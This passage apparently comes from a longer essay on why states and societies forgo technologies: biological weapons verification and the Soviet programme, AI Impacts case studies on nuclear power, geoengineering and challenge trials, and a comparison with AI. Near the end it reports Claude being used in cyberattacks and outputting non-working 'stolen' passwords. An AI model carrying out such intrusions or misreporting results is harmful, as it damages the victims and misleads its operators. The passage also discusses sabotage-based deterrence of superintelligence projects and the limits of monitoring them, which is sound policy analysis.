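Industry may have been less united than it looked. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told Meselson that the company would have welcomed inspectors in its factories, though not in its research laboratories. He said that a rival who copied a process could expect a lawsuit, and that the valuable secrets were elsewhere. He also said the industry's trade association had never consulted him. This is one man's opinion, given after the talks had collapsed.

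The American doubt about detection was more serious. In an invented example, 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are secretly working on weapons. Inspectors recognise 80% of the guilty ones and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones. They would then raise

0.8 × 10 = 8 correct alarms and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 26 would be correct. Inspectors could revisit the 208 suspicious sites, but each visit would cost money and reduce goodwill, and a guilty government could use the delay to remove evidence.

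Inspection can still work when inspectors have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave its inspectors unusually broad rights in Iraq. The Iraqi government denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, then admitted it in July 1995 after inspectors confronted it with evidence of purchases far beyond its hospitals' needs. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, and few other governments would accept inspections on such terms.

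### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. In 1973, a year after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which did much of the research for new weapons under cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. The military ran its own laboratories, and the agriculture ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

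Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height. Outsiders cannot check the figure exactly, and many of those people did support work or did not know the programme's purpose. Even with half that many people, the programme would have been one of the largest weapons projects of the Cold War.

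Soviet leaders had several reasons to want the programme. Wampler suggests that they never believed the United States had ended its own. A retired American general had publicly claimed in 1964 that biological weapons could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and the United States kept some defensive research secret. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The discovery may have strengthened Soviet suspicion, but it came too late to explain the programme's expansion, which began in the early 1970s.

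Soviet biologists had their own reason to support the programme. Their field had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that new genetic methods could produce better weapons. This fits Sagan's domestic politics model, with biologists in place of nuclear physicists.

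The first public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, one of the best-informed people in the field, investigated during the 1980s and found that explanation plausible. He needed access to the city to discover that it was false. In 1992 he led a team there, and they found that the victims had been in places along a line downwind of the plant.

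The West learned about the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Alibek later confirmed and extended his account. The British and American leaders raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they wanted his cooperation on many other matters. British and American experts visited some Soviet sites from 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for Sverdlovsk in 1992 and ordered an end to offensive work, but the visits stopped a few years later and never reached Russia's main military biological laboratories. The United States has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, either revived or never ended, which Russia denies.

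### What the treaty could and could not do

The Soviet case is strong evidence that a ban without verification will not stop a powerful government that wants the weapon. Signing the ban may even have helped the Soviet program, if it made the other side relax.

Such a treaty may still be useful. Meselson repeats an argument he heard from a former Soviet arms negotiator. If a treaty exists when officials are considering a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other governments find out. Leaders need each other to believe what they say, and a lie by a head of government can do far more damage than one by a junior official, ruining years of diplomacy.

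The argument depends on who takes part. The managers of the Soviet programme seem to have hidden it from most of the country's own diplomats, so for a long time few people could object.

Secrecy also gets harder to keep as a programme ages. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of exposure in any one year. The chance that someone exposes it within 17 years, the time between the Soviet signature and Pasechnik's defection, is

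1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58.

At 1% a year the figure is only 16%. A programme with tens of thousands of employees should be nearer the higher figure, while a small team could stay hidden much longer. Exposure must also bring a penalty if it is to deter. Western leaders chose not to punish Gorbachev, so *L* stayed low even after they knew. Inspectors would have raised the chance of discovery but could not have made Western governments willing to punish.

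### Why biological programmes fail

The simplest explanation for the lack of biological attacks by small states and terrorists is that they don't know how to build the weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that they do lack knowledge, but of a kind that can't be stolen in a document.

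Much of what experienced scientists know is tacit. They learn it by practice, often from colleagues, and cannot fully write it down. A new team with the right papers and equipment may still get poor results for years. When the Soviet government moved production from one site to another, the new staff had the official instructions but struggled until experienced people came to work beside them.

Organisation matters as well, because building a weapon requires specialists in different fields to solve problems together, and secrecy makes this harder. Soviet managers divided the work so that few people understood the whole. This improved security, but scientists repeated each other's mistakes. Political leaders made things worse when they demanded quick results, much as Saddam's son-in-law did with the Iraqi centrifuge team.

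A rough calculation shows why good scientists are not enough. If a project has to get through five stages and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance of success is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If secrecy and bad management cut the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance falls to about 8%.

The best-known failed biological weapons programme was run by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members and great wealth. It faced no inspections, because the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring about the end of the world. From 1990 the cult tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but none of these attempts caused a confirmed death.

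Asahara gave the biological weapons work to loyal followers who lacked experience. The group could not ask outsiders for help, and members had good reason to keep bad news from their leader. When one effort disappointed him, they moved on to another. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, far fewer than Asahara had hoped.

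Aum's failure does not show that the next group would fail. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, thought the cult might have learned from its mistakes with more time. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, a lawful programme had given the attacker the practical knowledge that Aum lacked.

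Practical difficulty therefore explains much of why terrorists and weak states lack effective biological weapons. It cannot explain the American renunciation, since the United States gave up a programme that worked. It also did not stop the Soviet Union, which had enough money and time to overcome bad organisation. Harris warns that new techniques are making modified microbes easier and cheaper to create, and are bringing in people from outside traditional laboratories. Turning a microbe into an effective weapon remains much harder than creating one.

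### Do biological weapons have a taboo of their own?

The political scientist Michelle Bentley argues in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, a 2023 essay in War on the Rocks, that biological weapons have their own taboo, distinct from the one on chemical weapons. Scholars often treat the two as a single taboo because both kinds of weapon recall poison and the Geneva Protocol banned them together.

American officials began to separate chemical from biological weapons. Nixon's order of November 1969 split what had been one programme. The next month Laird sent a memo asking colleagues to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". He argued that the two kinds of weapon differed in strategic purpose, in deterrent value and in how they might be used in retaliation. He also saw "potential humanitarian dividends" in the change. His distinctions were mostly practical, but they produced a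 stricter rule for biological weapons than for chemical ones. The United States kept nerve gas for retaliation for another two decades but kept no biological weapons for that purpose.

Governments' behaviour since then also suggests a strong stigma. No state openly claims a biological arsenal, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. The Soviet Union built a civilian organisation to disguise its biological weapons programme. Governments also accuse their rivals of making such weapons in order to discredit them. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were making biological weapons and complained formally to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. The charge could do political damage only because people find such weapons repellent.

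Cross doubts that norms do much without punishment. He found no evidence that Rhodesian officials discussed foreign opinion when they set up their programme. They were already under sanctions and believed their state was fighting for survival. He also points out that the number of chemical and biological programmes rose sharply in the Second World War, when the taboo supposedly already existed. Britain, for example, ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States in 1944, although the war ended before it received any.

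The Rhodesian example is less clear than Cross suggests. Officials who fail to discuss a norm may have ignored it, or they may have known they were breaking it and kept quiet. The programme's secrecy fits the second reading.

A larger difficulty is that a taboo on use is almost impossible to observe. A biological weapon would rarely have been more useful to a government than the alternatives, so non-use is weak evidence of a taboo. Secrecy, as with hidden gas stocks, shows that governments expect trouble if they are found out, but not that they are repelled by the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union employed some 60,000 people on biological weapons, which suggests that the leaders who gave the orders were not repelled by them. The evidence supports a strong stigma, separate from the one on gas, that attaches mainly to being caught with biological weapons.

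### Trying again to verify the ban

After the United States rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001, BWC members spent two decades on voluntary measures. They exchange annual reports about their laboratories and outbreaks, though many states send none. A support office of about four people handles the paperwork.

In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and put compliance and verification on the agenda for the first time since 2001. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before their next review conference, due by 2027. Progress has been slow. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on creating two modest bodies, one to review new science and one to coordinate help between members.

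Although the United States had ended the earlier talks, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it would lead an effort to enforce the treaty and develop an AI system to verify compliance. He did not say what the system would examine or who would run it.

Software could plausibly compare a government's declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images to pick out laboratories that deserve a closer look. It would raise false alarms, because a vaccine project and a weapons project can leave much the same traces. Better analysis would help most if it halved or quartered the number of false alarms. In the invented example, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alarms alongside the 8 correct ones. Someone would still have to visit the sites with the government's permission.

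Members would also need to trust the system. A state that suspects the United States of hiding its own programme is unlikely to accept the findings of American software it cannot examine.

The treaty still has no inspectors, though efforts to strengthen it continued through 2026. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on how science could help, from expert advice to practical tools. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) called the moment a defining test for the treaty. Two months later, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that new measures should cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and risks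 from AI. A wider scope would close gaps but would also give negotiators more to disagree about.

### Is "restrained by law or norms" the right label?

The United States gave up biological weapons mainly because its own forces barely wanted them and it did not want others to have them. Law cannot explain the decision, which came before the Biological Weapons Convention. Norms affected the timing and settled the question of toxins. "Restraint" is the wrong label, at least for the main cause, because restraint in the full sense means forgoing a gain, and the United States expected to be safer without the programme.

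The label does not fit the Soviet Union either, but for the opposite reason. Its leaders wanted the weapons and built them. Law and stigma pushed the work into hiding, which made it less efficient and eventually helped to produce defectors. They may also have discouraged use, though the Soviet Union never faced a war in which biological weapons were its best option.

The label "restrained by law or norms" fits better for the many capable states that have never had a programme, such as most of Europe today. Even there, the weapons' low usefulness and the law reinforce each other, and nobody can say how many of those states would have built the weapons without the treaty. "Unattractive to the strong, difficult for the weak, and shameful for everyone" is clumsier, but it is closer to the record. It also implies a more limited role for the treaty. A ban without inspections can keep an ambivalent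 government from drifting into a programme, but it completely failed to stop a government that was determined to have one.

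## Civilian technologies held back by regulators, professions and publics

A government that leaves a weapon unused may simply fear retaliation. Nobody threatens to retaliate against a country for building a power station or testing a vaccine, so with civilian technologies *R* drops out of the decision rule and leaves

*V* > *L* + *S*.

Civilian cases therefore allow a more direct comparison between regulation and cultural restraint, which relies on professional or public norms rather than enforcement. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three such cases in 2023. He looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others.

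| Technology | Who went without | Heninger's estimate of the value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | United States | $16 billion a year, plus $20–30 billion in climate damage and 2,000–20,000 deaths | Safety rules |
| Nuclear power | Germany | $3.4 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, for half its reactors | Government decision |
| Geoengineering | The world | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and activists |
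| COVID-19 challenge trials | United States | $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths | Ethics review |

### Nuclear power

American companies have completed only two reactors whose construction began after 1978, both in Georgia. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger blames this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which kept tightening its rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. Heninger is unsure whether the rules tightened because the regulator had no stake in new plants or because activists deliberately used regulation to stop them.

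His estimate of the cost starts from South Korea, which builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. At Korean construction costs, electricity that now costs $150 per megawatt-hour would cost

0.2 × $150 + 0.8 × $150 ÷ 4 = $60.

Heninger takes this to be about $20 less than coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear power would save

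0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion,

or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

This saving depends on replacing coal, because Heninger estimates that cheap nuclear power would cost about as much as natural gas. By 2022 coal supplied only 20% of American electricity, so the new reactors would have had to replace all of it. Reactors that replaced gas instead would save almost no money, but would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year from air pollution.

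Regulation also explains less of the rise in cost than Heninger suggests. According to MIT News, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 50 years of American construction data found that changes in safety rules were only one of many causes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that indirect costs, such as paying engineers and managers, made up 72% of the increase in one sample of plants. Some of those people were probably needed because the rules kept changing, so the finding doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole ninefold increase to safety rules.

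Germany is easier to judge because it closed reactors that already worked. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close all of the country's reactors, and the last shut in April 2023. A country that builds no new reactors may find them too expensive, but cost is a poor reason to close old ones. Heninger cites an estimate that keeping an existing American plant running costs $29 per megawatt-hour, against $129 to $198 for electricity from a new one.

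Heninger's German figures come from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2019), which puts the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. That leaves at most $3.6 billion for everything else, which fits Heninger's $3.4 billion. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022) gives a lower total of between €3 billion and €8 billion. Even €3 billion is many times the $0.2 billion a year that Heninger gives for the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste.

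Italy and France are neighbours but differ sharply over nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and 94% of voters rejected it again in 2011. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, under a plan its government adopted after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors work equally well in both countries, so politics must explain much of the difference.

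### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate to offset global warming. In a second AI Impacts case study titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger considers the most widely discussed method, spreading fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. He estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and perhaps another $100 billion indirectly, through lower solar power output and possibly poorer harvests.

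No general law forbade geoengineering. Some treaties might apply, but governments wrote them for other purposes, and some seem to encourage geoengineering while others discourage it. The restraint came mainly from scientists. Until 2006, a taboo kept publication down to one or two papers a year. That year the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who had the standing to break the taboo, published an article on geoengineering, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

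The opposition then moved to experiments. Between 2010 and 2023, researchers twice tried to arrange outdoor experiments connected with this method, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and the agencies that fund research tend to follow their advice. Environmental groups also campaigned against particular experiments, sometimes with indigenous groups.

Heninger's benefit of $1–10 trillion is roughly the whole cost of climate change, so it assumes that the method works and that its side effects are small. Both assumptions are disputed. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, warns that the particles would disrupt rainfall, might damage the ozone layer and would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts wrote in September 2025 that geoengineering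 was extremely unlikely to work. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, argues that campaigners have exaggerated the harm from climate change, since wealth and better infrastructure protect people from much of it. If so, geoengineering would prevent less damage.

Even with these doubts, the norm's effect on research is fairly clear, since a small experiment would be inexpensive and would help to settle them. But the doubts make it much less clear that the norm has stopped anyone from using the technology.

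### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease by chance. In a challenge trial, they infect them on purpose, which takes fewer people and less time. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so Heninger puts the loss from the delay at

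2/25 × $10 trillion = $0.8 trillion to 2/25 × $22 trillion ≈ $1.8 trillion.

The same method gives 90,000 to 110,000 deaths. When he instead compares monthly deaths before and after vaccination began, he gets only 20,000.

The two months are the weakest part of the estimate, because Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished their preparation by July 2020. They must first grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, which he says usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. If they had started in March 2020 and needed only eight months, they could have begun testing vaccines in November and finished in January 2021, after Pfizer and Moderna had announced the results of their ordinary trials in November.

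He also blames the wrong people, at least in this case. He stresses the caution of the institutional review boards that approve medical research in the United States. One official in the ethics-review industry said that boards would be very reluctant to approve a challenge trial without safeguards such as a weakened strain (*United Kingdom begins first COVID-19 human challenge study*). But *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) found that companies and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the important decisions. Pfizer and Moderna saw no need for challenge trials once the government was paying to speed up the ordinary ones. Johnson & Johnson and the NIH both had strains made as a precaution, but neither strain was ready in time to help.

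*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) likewise found a much smaller benefit. It used simulations to compare challenge trials with other designs under 756 sets of assumptions. The challenge trial did best if researchers could set it up quickly or the disease spread slowly, and it then prevented about 8,000 more American deaths than the next best design. In most other cases, it did worse than an ordinary trial that researchers could adjust as results came in.

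The risks of human challenge trials were acceptable by the standards of medical research. A review of earlier trials, described in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, found that 0.2% of volunteers had serious adverse events and none died. Britain went ahead with a COVID trial in 2021, with £33.6 million from its government, after researchers had put a healthy young volunteer's risk of death at 1 in 250,000. Plotkin and Morrison, who advocate the method, complain in *Human challenge trials hold promise for next-generation COVID vaccines* (2022) that the United States ran none, although nearly 40,000 people worldwide had expressed interest in volunteering.

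Norms still had some influence on the American decision. Rosenheck notes that a volunteer's death could have damaged trust in the NIH and in vaccines generally, and that Johnson & Johnson had a reputation to protect. But ordinary trials tested vaccines at least as fast as challenge trials would have, so the absence of challenge trials in this pandemic was mostly a case of practical failure.

### How norms and rules strengthen each other

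Earlier restraint may have contributed to that failure. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, little more than one a year, so few had experience with them. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the lessons of the three cases for AI Impacts, suspects that more practice would have made researchers better at running these trials, though he is not sure how much better.

Korzekwa describes a loop that often begins with public alarm. In the early 1970s Americans learned of several abuses in medical research, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. Congress responded in 1974 with the law that created institutional review boards. Once such rules exist, professional shame makes them stronger. Korzekwa thinks a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would suffer more from losing its standing among doctors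 than from a fine, and might not survive.

Rules and stigma keep people from using a technology, so they learn less about it. Opponents of geoengineering, for example, object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, even though showing that would require experiments.

Blocked use also keeps costs high. Many technologies become cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time the total number built doubles. If that fraction is 20%, a technology whose builders double their output three times ends up at

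0.8³ ≈ 51%

of its original cost. If a rule stops them after the first doubling, the cost stays at 80%, and a rival that people keep building may overtake it. Someone who compares the two later will find an expensive technology that few people want and call it a practical failure. The American army's unreadiness for gas warfare in 1942 had a similar history.

Korzekwa believes this happened to nuclear power, which became cheaper as companies built more of it, but only until about 1970. The American record only partly supports him. In *Nuclear Power*, a review of the MIT study, Van Doren reports that companies built 107 plants between 1967 and 1978, and that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. A lack of practice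 may explain why costs stayed high after 1978, but it doesn't explain why they rose before then, while builders were getting plenty of practice.

Regulators' own incentives help to keep the loop going. If they approve something that goes wrong, everyone blames them, but they get little credit when it goes well and little blame for turning down something good. Suppose a new treatment has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Approving it benefits society, because

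0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85.

If regulators receive all of the blame but only 2% of the credit, the sum for them is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 200 = −8.1,

and they will refuse. Review boards have even less reason to say yes. Heninger notes that they do not have to justify their decisions, that researchers cannot appeal, and that the prestige of a discovery rarely reaches the board that approved it.

This incentive can change in an emergency. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, moved much faster than usual and authorised two vaccines within weeks of the trial results. Newspapers were reporting COVID-19 deaths every day, so people could see the harm from delay and would have blamed the agency for it. People who die of air pollution from a coal plant that a reactor might have replaced are harder to recognise as victims of delay.

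### Who would have gained?

The figures in Heninger's table are mostly gains to whole societies, but *V* in the decision rule is the gain to whoever decides. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

A country that used geoengineering would gain far less than the world as a whole. Heninger estimates in one place that a large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, and in another that its net gain would be about $10 billion. The second figure is between 0.1% and 1% of the global benefit. The country would also risk being blamed for every drought and late monsoon elsewhere. Other potential users had even less reason to act. A coastal city can build sea defences for the same price or less, and an oil company might lose important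 markets in a backlash. With so little private gain at stake, even a weak norm could have been enough to prevent geoengineering.

Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more by starting vaccine sales two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand was not changing that quickly and the companies might just have sold the same doses sooner.

The benefits of nuclear power go mainly to people who breathe cleaner air, and companies cannot charge them for it. Some companies gain when reactors close. The German phase-out raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

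Korzekwa partly answers his own objection. Some of the gains were private, since cheaper electricity and faster drug trials are worth billions to the companies involved. Public agencies also exist partly to pursue benefits that no company can capture, and they often spend a lot doing so.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the case that best withstands the objection. The reactors' owners wanted to keep them running and went to court over the closures. The government closed them anyway, even though it answered to the people who would pay higher bills and breathe dirtier air. However, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to conclude that the phase-out was worthwhile. If German leaders did so, they believed that closing the reactors was a gain, and they were not resisting a temptation.

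### Two ways to misread an absence

Civilian technologies can be absent for many reasons besides rules and norms. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies. The flying shuttle was introduced only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, until buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and better for touring. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and conflicts of interest among the French elite helped end work on a train that floated on air.

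His list also includes most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states once considered, and weapons that governments turned down, such as radiological "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Maas's warning that abandoned technologies look unworkable in hindsight applies to all of these cases. He adds that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the machines that nobody built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record, so he thinks his list may be too short.

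People who collect cases of restraint can make the opposite mistake and count practical failures as restraint. Almost every abandoned technology had critics who can be credited with stopping it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships among its plausible but uninvestigated cases of resisted temptation, although aeroplanes did most of the same work faster. In another AI Impacts essay, Heninger mentions that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers, but an army that tried would wait almost twenty years for recruits who might not be good soldiers. Maas himself attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to cost as well as risk.

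The decline of weather modification has several possible explanations. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies disappear, gives a different account in Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* (2019). Cloud seeding, in which aircraft release chemicals to make rain, was popular with American farmers until the public learned that the armed forces had used it in Vietnam. After the outcry, federal research spending fell from about $100 million a year in 1974, adjusted for inflation, to barely $1 million by 2000. Public anger ended the federal programme, but small operators still use cloud seeding against drought. Scientists also still disagree about how well it works, which would have made the federal programme easier to cut.

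A better test is to look for a place where the suspected restraint is missing. France's reactors show that a rich country could find nuclear power worth having, so practical failure cannot fully explain why Italy has none. We can't make the same comparison for geoengineering because nobody has tried it on a large scale. Another test is to see what happens when restraint weakens.

### Where restraint has weakened since 2025

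Nuclear power has recovered furthest. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out law. In March 2026 the commission issued a permit for a new type of reactor in Wyoming. But Germany has kept its reactors closed, and Taiwan shut its last one in May 2025.

Climate policy and the loss of Russian gas had already made reactors more attractive in Europe. In the United States, technology companies need electricity for AI data centres. C3 News Magazine reports that Amazon has agreed to invest in small reactors in Virginia and Washington state, and that Constellation Energy will reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and sell all its output to Microsoft. Another reactor there melted down in 1979, in the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power.

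The Microsoft deal bears on Korzekwa's doubt about who gains. A customer that badly needs steady power can get much of a reactor's value, and restraint weakened soon after such customers appeared. But reopening an old plant doesn't show that anyone can build new ones cheaply.

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli geoengineering company, raised $60 million from private investors in October 2025 to develop reflective particles and ways to spread them. Earlier that year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor experiments. Kaufman reports that some scientists are becoming more open to the idea as climate forecasts worsen. The old norm depended largely on the scientists who advise grant agencies, and a company with private investors does not need their approval.

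Governments have not agreed on what should replace the norm. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) judges current systems of governance inadequate and describes the European Union's approach as mixed. In 2025, as the scientists' norm was weakening, Florida made geoengineering a crime, partly because of public alarm over a conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray people with chemicals.

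Investors have also begun to back human embryo editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. In 2025 two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. More precise tools have made embryo editing look safer than it did in 2018, but in May 2025 several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to make babies.

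American law has changed less than investors' attitudes. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The companies can do laboratory research in the United States, but to produce a child they would have to persuade Congress to lift the ban or move the work to a country that allows it.

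## How AI compares with the three weapons

Unlike a gas shell, which has one use, AI has so many that Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They say a promise to fight without AI would be like a promise in the late 19th century to fight without industry. Governments of that period did negotiate over specific industrial products, such as submarines, gas and exploding bullets, and some of those agreements held.

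A ban on AI could target the most capable general systems, military uses or civilian uses. The most capable general systems, often called frontier models, learn from huge amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips, and can write, program and plan. Military uses include drones that choose their own targets and software that could launch nuclear weapons. Civilian uses range from medical diagnosis to software that guesses employees' emotions from their faces. Practical failure, law or taboo could keep one of these out of use but may have no effect on the others.

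### What AI is worth to its users

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, much of it for AI. Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, *V* in the decision rule is large for the people deciding whether to build AI, as well as for society.

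AI already has military value. In Ukraine, software in some attack drones takes over the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone. The think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that the software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

AI is also useful for breaking into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By the company's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. But Claude's output included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

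This kind of unreliability can make a particular system a practical failure. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs, though it said it still expected to use the technology one day. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most software that infers workers' emotions, partly because the science behind it is weak. This ban resembles the ban on gas, because employers lose little by going without a product that may not work.

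Practical failure is unlikely to remove AI as a whole, because people usually replace a bad AI system with a better one. Armies lost interest in gas partly because cheap masks and suits protected soldiers from it, and AI in general has no such countermeasure. Jamming, which defeats drones that need a pilot, has made drones that steer themselves more valuable.

For a halt to frontier training, the relevant *V* is only the value that further training would add, which is smaller than the value of all AI. If today's models are worth 100 units to a country and the next generation would be worth 130, a country that halts training but keeps using today's models gives up 30 units. This is still a large loss, and a government that fears a rival will get the next generation first would estimate it as much higher.

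### Hard to train, easy to copy

Technical difficulty protects the world from AI much less than from biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, as well as rare skill much like the practical knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. But the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without learning how to train it.

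Heninger concludes in his AI Impacts essay that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of existing technology. Controls on the most capable AI systems therefore have to work before training ends or keep the weights from leaking afterwards.

### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Fear of retaliation in kind can discourage some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on a country that can launch its own. It does less to discourage countries from developing AI, especially if the first to succeed could disarm its rivals.

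Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different threat. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

A rival could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. In the rule for building a bomb, sabotage lowers *q*, the chance that the programme succeeds. A government that expects every bid for dominance to fail has little reason to pay for one.

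*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique published by *AI Frontiers*, lists what the proposal needs to stay stable. States must be able to watch each other's projects, communicate and verify what they are told, and develop means of sabotage. They should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states need red lines they can monitor, and the ability and will to act when a rival crosses one.

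The critique argues that monitoring is the hardest part. Chips and data centres are visible but an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it in time, or happen in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying could itself worsen relations, because an agent who monitors a project can also steal from it.

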